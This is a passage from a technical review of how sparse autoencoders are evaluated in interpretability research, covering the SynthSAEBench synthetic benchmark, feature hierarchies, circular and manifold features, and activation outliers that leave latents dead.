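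Biological taxonomies provide a more natural hierarchy. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) trained a Matryoshka SAE on a network's representations of photographs from iNaturalist, a collection labelled by species. The SAE's nested groups had 3, 16, 69, 359 and 1,536 latents, to match the numbers of kingdoms, phyla, classes, orders and families. For each latent, the experimenters took the 16 images that activated it most and scored each pair by the most specific category the two images shared, where 1 means the same kingdom and 4 the same order.

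The averages were 3.33, 2.92, 3.85, 3.86 and 4.06, from the smallest group to the largest. According to the paper, this suggests that the two hierarchies can be aligned, but the match is loose. Latents for whole kingdoms would have values much nearer to 1, and the first group was more specific on average than the second. The measure may also exaggerate specificity, since a latent for all animals could respond most strongly to 16 photographs of ducks. Only the labels are known, and the network may not organise species as biologists do.

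Hidden Markov models are the clearest example of how a network's variables can differ from the generator's. A hidden Markov model moves at random between hidden states and emits a visible symbol at each step. *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling* (2026) uses one with three states. The generator is always in exactly one state, but a network that sees only the symbols has to estimate which. The paper extends earlier experiments, which found that transformers represent the probabilities of the three states, for example 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The possible combinations of probabilities form a triangle with one corner for each state.

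This is a poor fit for an SAE because all three values are usually above zero. In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) therefore looks for groups of latents that together cover a triangle or a similar shape with more corners. He first validated the method on a transformer trained on a hidden Markov model with known geometry, then found 13 candidate groups in Gemma 2 9B. The position within the shape predicted more than any single latent in only a few of these groups, and he describes the evidence as preliminary.

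### Supervised feature dictionaries in GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues use an existing language model, GPT-2 small, and restrict its inputs to sentences with a known structure, such as "When Anna and Tom went home, Tom gave a book to", which the model should complete with "Anna". Three attributes describe each sentence: the name to be predicted, the repeated name, and which of the two comes first. Earlier research had identified the parts of GPT-2 that perform this task and shown that those parts depend on these attributes.

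Makelov and colleagues approximate each activation as the overall average plus one vector per attribute:

$$a \approx \bar{a} + u_{\text{predicted}} + u_{\text{repeated}} + u_{\text{order}}$$

The vector for "Anna" as the predicted name is the average activation over sentences with that answer, minus the overall average. These vectors are estimates of the network's directions, so Makelov and colleagues checked them by editing activations. To change the predicted name from Anna to Maria, they subtracted Anna's vector and added Maria's. They then compared the model's next word with the word it gave when they instead inserted the activation from a real sentence about Maria.

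An SAE had to make the same edit by removing one latent and adding another. Makelov and colleagues also measured how much of the reconstruction each edit removed, because an SAE with one latent for every possible sentence could otherwise pass by replacing the entire activation.

In the first version of the paper, from May 2024, Makelov and colleagues concluded that SAEs fell short of the supervised vectors. They also found that SAEs could miss an attribute if another was even slightly stronger, and could split a two-valued attribute into many latents. The version published in 2025 adds gated SAEs, which compute separately whether a latent fires and how strongly, and TopK SAEs. Both types came close to the supervised vectors when trained on the task's own sentences. However, the TopK SAEs used exactly three active latents, a favourable setting for a task with three attributes. Ordinary L1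 SAEs remained clearly worse, especially when trained on general text.

The method takes considerable work for each new task. In *SAGE*, Venhoff, Calinescu and colleagues (2024) propose automating part of this work by finding the activations relevant to a task and computing the reference features there, so that the method can scale to large models.

In a feature hierarchy, a reference direction computed from averages can also mix a child feature with its parent. In the earlier five-feature family, "animal" fires on 20% of samples and each child on 2%. The average over samples with a dog, minus the overall average, contains 0.98 of the "dog" direction and 0.80 of the "animal" direction. Its cosine similarity with the true "dog" direction is 0.77, so the reference would resemble an absorbed latent. Subtracting the average over animal samples without a dog instead would raise the similarity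 to 0.98.

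## Deciding what a synthetic result says about a real model

SynthSAEBench involves no trained network, so applying its results to a language model requires an argument. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that the benchmark is an easy case for SAEs, so a design that fails on it will probably fail on a language model too. They also argue that SAEs behave on the benchmark much as they do on language models.

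### The lower-bound argument

SynthSAEBench satisfies the linear representation hypothesis by construction. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso call it a lower-bound test because an SAE design that fails when the hypothesis holds is unlikely to work on a real model, where the hypothesis may not hold.

A synthetic benchmark can provide evidence against an SAE design but cannot show that the design works on a real model. Failure on the benchmark counts against the design only if the synthetic task is easier than the real one in every respect that affects the result. If the benchmark is harder in some respect, an SAE could fail for that reason alone and still do well on a language model.

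The benchmark's paper calls it a best-case scenario for SAEs. But in *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs*, one of the benchmark's creators writes that they "intentionally designed this model to be difficult for SAEs", with hierarchy, correlation and superposition. Both descriptions can be right only if language models are at least as difficult for SAEs in each of these respects.

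The random child directions remove the overlap between siblings that the geometric account predicts, which makes the benchmark easier for ordinary SAEs. They also make it harder for an SAE built to use a shared subspace, like the one by Muchane and colleagues, because they remove its advantage. A poor score for such a design would therefore not show that it fails on language models.

The firing rules probably make the benchmark harder for an SAE than a real model would be. Most parents in SynthSAEBench-16k almost never fire without a child, which strongly encourages absorption. Text often mentions an animal without saying what kind, so an SAE trained on a language model may get many more examples of the parent firing alone.

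### Whether the overlap is realistic

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso justify the benchmark's overlap by comparing it with Gemma 2-2B. They calculate that a billion random directions in about 2,000 dimensions would have roughly the same $\rho_{mm}$ as the benchmark, 0.15. Larger models would have less overlap, with $\rho_{mm}$ falling below 0.1 at 6,000 dimensions even for ten trillion features.

This comparison covers only each feature's closest neighbour. The total interference from $k$ other active features in $D$ dimensions is roughly $\sqrt{k/D}$ times the strength of one firing, which is 0.21 in the benchmark. Gemma 2-2B has 2,304 dimensions and would reach the same level with about 100 active features, but nobody knows how many it has. The rough figure of 200 from *Sparse but Wrong* would give 0.29, making the benchmark easier than Gemma, while 34 active features would give 0.12, making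 it harder.

### The narrow SAE

The recommended SAE has only one latent for every four true features, which makes the task harder and lowers the realistic maximum for MCC to about 0.87.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso reply that SAEs on language models are always narrower than the number of true features, and they want designs that recover features cleanly despite having too few latents. This is a good reason to test narrow SAEs, but it is hard to reconcile with calling the benchmark a best case. The ratio of four features per latent is also a guess. Training the same designs with 16,384 latents would show which failures come from the width.

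They also point out that the overall ranking of designs held under nearly all their changes to the synthetic data. But none of these experiments changed the SAE's width or gave siblings related directions, so the doubts about both remain. Korznikov and colleagues found the reverse ranking on the same benchmark, which is another reason for caution.

### An attempt to transfer a better design

The post about autonomous research describes a direct attempt to transfer an improvement from the benchmark to language models. Its author had Claude, Anthropic's language model, try to raise the benchmark scores. This produced the SAE described earlier, which matches the logistic probes' F1 of 0.97.

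One main change was a new encoder based on LISTA, an algorithm from a 2010 paper. The encoder first computes the latents as usual, then compares the reconstruction with the activation and uses the error to correct the latents. A setting called eta controls the size of each correction. Using more than three rounds of correction raised explained variance but made the latents track the true features less well.

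The encoder seemed to break on language models when eta was 0.3. At smaller values, the author could not distinguish any benefit from noise. The author suspects Claude over-optimised for one synthetic model, and estimates that properly testing a single change on language models can easily cost more than $1,000. A commenter reported reaching an even higher F1 of 0.989 by switching off active latents that contribute little to the reconstruction, but had not tested this on a language model.

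These results are consistent with the lower-bound argument, which does not imply that success will transfer. But they show that a large gain on the benchmark is weak evidence of a gain on a language model.

### Five familiar findings

The second argument is that five findings from language models also appear on SynthSAEBench. All five come from work published in 2024 or 2025, before the benchmark appeared in February 2026. Chanin co-authored SAEBench, which Karvonen and colleagues presented in July 2025, and ran some of the earlier Matching Pursuit experiments. Reproducing these findings therefore only checks the benchmark against known results, which is much weaker evidence than predicting something new.

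Several of the findings would probably appear on much less realistic data as well.

| Finding on language models | What else could produce it |
|---|---|
| Matryoshka SAEs have better latents despite worse reconstruction | The nested loss gives up some reconstruction on almost any data. The better latents probably depend on a hierarchy, but the innermost SAE also has exactly as many latents as the benchmark has roots |
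| Matching Pursuit SAEs reconstruct well but have poor latents | Repeatedly fitting the remaining error improves reconstruction whenever directions overlap, whether or not they match features |
| Logistic probes detect concepts better than SAEs | Probes have labels |
| A higher L0 raises recall and lowers precision | Latents that fire more often usually catch more true firings and cause more false ones |
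| BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs perform about equally well | Both discard latents below a cut-off, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tuned JumpReLU for synthetic data |

A finding is evidence that the benchmark is realistic only to the extent that an unrealistic benchmark would be unlikely to produce it. Suppose a finding is certain to appear on a realistic benchmark and has a 90% chance of appearing on an unrealistic one. Observing it then multiplies the odds that the benchmark is realistic by 1/0.9, or about 1.1. If four of the five findings are like this and the fifth, the Matryoshka result, has a one-in-three chance of appearing on an unrealistic benchmark, all five together multiply the odds by about 4.6, assuming they are independent. These probabilities are illustrative, but they show why five matches can be only modest evidence.

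The published experiments vary the depth of the feature trees but never remove the hierarchy. Repeating the comparison without it would show which findings depend on it. Results can also differ between the benchmark and language models. For example, Matching Pursuit SAEs had no dead latents on SynthSAEBench but many dead or duplicated ones in Choi and colleagues' tests on real models.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose a more demanding test for future work. Researchers would build synthetic models based on competing theories of representation, train SAEs on each, and see which models best reproduce how SAEs train on language models.

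### Where the bottleneck lies

Critics sometimes say that SAEs fail because language models do not represent concepts as single directions. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso respond that SAEs also fail when every concept is a single direction. They conclude that the bottleneck is the SAEs and their training, not the representation hypothesis.

The first half of this conclusion is well supported. SAEs have faults even on ideal data, so their failures on language models do not prove the hypothesis wrong. But the experiment cannot show that the hypothesis is right, or that better SAEs would solve the problem on a real model, because the model could have curved features even if the SAEs are also faulty.

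The SAE that Claude developed can be used to distinguish the two explanations, because it largely solves the detection problem on this benchmark. If designs like this repeatedly fail to improve results on language models, the synthetic data is probably missing an important difficulty. The current scores on language models are too noisy to show which explanation is right.

### Features with more than one dimension

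Some concepts seem to need more than one direction. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, define when a multi-dimensional feature is more than a collection of simpler ones. They call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift splits it into two parts, $a$ and $b$, that meet either of these conditions:

- The parts are statistically independent, so $p(a, b) = p(a)\,p(b)$.
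- The parts are never active together.

A circle of weekdays is irreducible. If each day has coordinates $(\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$, knowing one coordinate restricts the other to at most two values, and both coordinates are usually non-zero. Rotating the circle does not change this. By contrast, a family of mutually exclusive siblings in SynthSAEBench is reducible, because only one sibling can fire at a time. Engels and colleagues suggest dog breeds as a natural example of mutually exclusive features.

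Engels and colleagues searched for irreducible features by grouping SAE latents with similar decoder directions and reconstructing activations from one group at a time. They found circles for days, months and years in GPT-2, and for days and months in Mistral 7B, an open language model. Experiments that edited the activations of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B support the conclusion that both models used the circles to answer questions that require counting forward in days or months. The SAEs had therefore preserved the circles but spread each one over a group of latents.

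An SAE can keep adding latents to such a feature. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) describes L1 SAEs trained on points around a circle. The SAEs' loss kept falling as they covered the circle with dozens of latents, each responding to a smaller section. The paper raises the concern that an SAE might keep adding latents to common features in this way instead of learning rarer ones.

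A small independent calculation shows how that could happen. Suppose a feature takes values evenly around a circle of radius 1, and the SAE reconstructs each point with the nearest of $m$ evenly spaced latents. The average squared error is

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1 - \frac{\sin(2\pi/m)}{2\pi/m}\right)$$

which is 0.064 for 7 latents and 0.017 for 14. If the circular feature is active on 10% of samples, each of the seven extra latents reduces the overall error by about 0.0007 on average. A latent for an ordinary feature of strength 1 reduces the error by that feature's firing rate. The SAE therefore gains more from dividing the circle further than from learning a feature that fires on 0.05% of samples, the lowest intended rate in SynthSAEBench-16k.

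### Manifolds and polytopes

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, extend this idea to curves and surfaces, which they call manifolds. They model an activation as a sum of points, one from each active manifold:

$$a = \sum_{i \in S} f_i(m_i)$$

Here $S$ is the set of active concepts, $m_i$ is a position on the manifold for concept $i$, and $f_i$ maps that manifold into activation space. The linear representation hypothesis is the special case in which every manifold is a straight ray.

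Bhalla and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B sentences that differed mainly in one quantity, such as age, temperature or colour. The activations at layer 19 formed smooth curves and surfaces, with similar meanings close together. Moving an activation gradually from the centre for "Wednesday" to the centre for "Thursday" changed the model's output probabilities smoothly. This suggests that the shapes affect the model's behaviour, though the researchers say it remains open whether the shapes are manifolds in the strict mathematical sense.

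Bhalla and colleagues built synthetic data from known manifolds in 128 dimensions to study SAEs. An SAE can represent a manifold well by using a small fixed group of latents for the whole shape, or it can give each latent its own section of the manifold. With 512 latents, SAEs came closest to the fixed groups when about four latents were active. They split each manifold among unrelated latents when fewer were active, and used many redundant latents for each point when more were active. Bhalla and colleagues report that SAEs generally end up with an inefficient mixture of the two solutions.

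MCC would be misleading for manifolds because they have no single correct direction to match. Bhalla and colleagues instead measure how well a small group of latents can reconstruct each manifold. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso want to add manifolds to their benchmark, but note that scoring SAEs on them is difficult.

Bhalla and colleagues reach nearly the opposite conclusion to Chanin and Garriga-Alonso. They argue that many SAE failures arise because researchers look for single directions in curved geometry. For example, different training runs may learn different latents because there are many equally good ways to divide a curve. In his audit, Chanin cites a finding that only about 30% of latents recur when the same SAE is trained with another random seed. SynthSAEBench could help test the manifold explanation because every feature in it is a single direction. If equally few latents recur there,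 manifolds are not needed to explain the instability.

In 2025, Thomas Fel and other researchers proposed another alternative, the Minkowski Representation Hypothesis. As Chanin and Garriga-Alonso summarise it, a transformer's softmax operation, which turns scores into positive weights that add up to 1, produces polytopes in activation space. Three sibling features would form a triangle, like the state probabilities in the hidden Markov experiments, whereas the benchmark's exclusion rule allows only the corners. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest replacing that rule with a softer one based on softmax, which would pose the same problem for SAEs as the state probabilities do.

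### Meaning, context and unknown settings

Features in SynthSAEBench are numbered vectors with no meaning beyond their place in the data, though a reader might label them "dog" or "animal". The benchmark can therefore show whether a latent detects feature 317, but not whether a person would interpret that latent correctly or whether a human concept corresponds to one feature.

The generator also draws every sample separately, so there is no surrounding text. In a language model, the words before a token affect which features are active and may change how the model represents them. Bhalla and colleagues cite several studies in which patterns within a prompt produced new geometric arrangements, which a fixed dictionary of directions cannot reproduce.

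Even if the general form of the synthetic data is right, nobody knows the correct settings. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that they cannot determine how many features a language model has, how strongly those features correlate or how much hierarchy there is. They also warn of "unknown unknowns", properties that nobody has thought to include. Some properties of activations are easier to check because measuring them doesn't require knowing the features.

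### A worked case: activation outliers

Simon, Adams and Zou (2026) studied one such property in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*. With the same settings, almost no latents were dead on GPT-2, but 72% were dead on AlphaFold3, a model that predicts protein structure. They traced the difference to dimensions whose values are large and nearly constant on every input.

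Suppose one dimension is always about 1,000 and the others vary by about 1. A latent with a weight of +0.01 on that dimension receives a constant +10 and fires on everything. With a weight of −0.01, it receives −10 and never fires. In general, before any biases have been learned, a latent's input is

$$w \cdot a = w \cdot \mu + w \cdot (a - \mu)$$

where $w$ is its encoder weights and $\mu$ is the average activation. The first term is constant, and only the second depends on the sample. Simon and colleagues measure the imbalance with

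$$\gamma = \frac{\|\mu\|}{\|\sigma\|}$$

where $\sigma$ lists the standard deviation of each dimension. They derive the share of latents that can never rise above zero at the start of training:

$$P(\text{dead}) = \Phi\left(-\frac{C}{\gamma}\right)$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, and $C$ is about 4.26 for a check of 100,000 samples. The formula gives almost no dead latents at $\gamma = 1$, 20% at $\gamma = 5$ and 42% at $\gamma = 20$. A TopK SAE has many more dead latents, because the latents with the largest constant terms take all the top-k places.

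Simon and colleagues tested this on synthetic data with 100 features in 50 dimensions, five of them active on each sample, and no hierarchy. They added a constant $\gamma$ to one dimension, and each increase in $\gamma$ produced more dead latents. Training eventually revived many of them, but at $\gamma = 30$ or more, 75–90% were still dead after 2 million steps, because the SAE's bias moved toward the average activation very slowly.

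Setting the bias close to the average activation before training fixed the problem. At $\gamma = 40$, this raised the average best cosine similarity between true features and latents from 0.38 to 0.97. Random directions would score about 0.35 by an independent estimate, so the SAE without this change had learned almost nothing about the features.

### What the outlier study found in real models

Simon and colleagues then measured $\gamma$ in 454 layers of 19 models trained on text, images, proteins or DNA. Its rank correlation with the share of dead latents at the start of training was 0.82 for latents that could never rise above zero and 0.89 for those that TopK never selected. The formula sometimes predicted too many dead latents, because real activations are occasionally more extreme than a normal distribution would predict.

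They also applied the remedy to real models. On AlphaFold3, it reduced dead latents at the start of training from 98% to under 5%. On ESM3, a protein model, an SAE with 8,192 latents captured 127 of 187 known biological concepts, up from 73. Results on GPT-2 and the Pythia models changed little because those models already had low $\gamma$.

The remedy was not enough on Evo1, a model of DNA sequences. At the layer studied, 73% of latents were still dead at the start of training and about 58% at the end. Four of Evo1's 4,096 principal components, the directions along which activations vary most, accounted for 99% of the variance, so only latents aligned with those four could activate strongly enough for TopK to keep them. Rescaling the activations to vary equally in every direction solved this second problem, which varying $\gamma$ alone in the synthetic data could not have revealed.

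SynthSAEBench-16k has neither problem. A rough independent calculation from its settings gives a $\gamma$ of about 0.2, or 0.4 with the larger of its two published offsets, and no single direction contains more than about 1% of the variance. An SAE design could therefore do well on the benchmark and still lose most of its latents on a protein model.

The outlier study is persuasive because Simon and colleagues could measure the suspected cause in real models and then remove it. Researchers can't do the same with hierarchy or superposition, since measuring either requires knowing the true features. A close fit to synthetic data is not enough evidence about a real model. The formula in *HiPACE* fitted synthetic data well but failed its first preregistered test on WordNet families.

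### Matching the test to the claim

Comparing SAE designs on language models takes several metrics and several training runs. Chanin found a moderate average rank correlation between metrics (0.44) when the SAEs differed greatly, but only 0.08 for four variants of one design. Tests on real models can therefore confirm a large advantage seen on synthetic data more easily than a small one.

The table lists what a synthetic result can establish for different claims and what researchers should then test on real models.

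| Claim | What a synthetic result can show | Real-model test that must follow |
|---|---|---|
| Design A beats design B | A recovers known features better at the same L0, width and training budget | Train both on several models with several seeds, and look for differences larger than the noise on metrics that passed the audit |
| Design A will fail on language models | A fails on data with particular properties | Check whether the models have those properties, or train A on them directly |
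| This failure has this cause | Changing only the suspected cause produces the failure | Measure the cause in real models, check that it predicts the failure, then remove it and see whether the failure disappears |
| This remedy works | The remedy prevents the failure and improves recovery of known features | Apply it to models that have the failure and look for exceptions, as with Evo1 |
| This metric measures feature recovery | The metric ranks SAEs in the same order as the true features do | Repeat it with different seeds, test it on deliberately damaged SAEs, and compare it with partial ground truth such as board positions |
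| This latent is a true feature of the model | Nothing about the particular latent, only how often similar evidence identifies true features in synthetic data | Check that it recurs across seeds, detects new examples of the concept, changes the output as expected when edited, and does better than latents from random baselines |
| Language models represent concepts as single directions | How SAEs would behave if the claim were true | Compare SAEs on real models with the predictions of rival synthetic models, and test whether edits work better along straight lines or curves |
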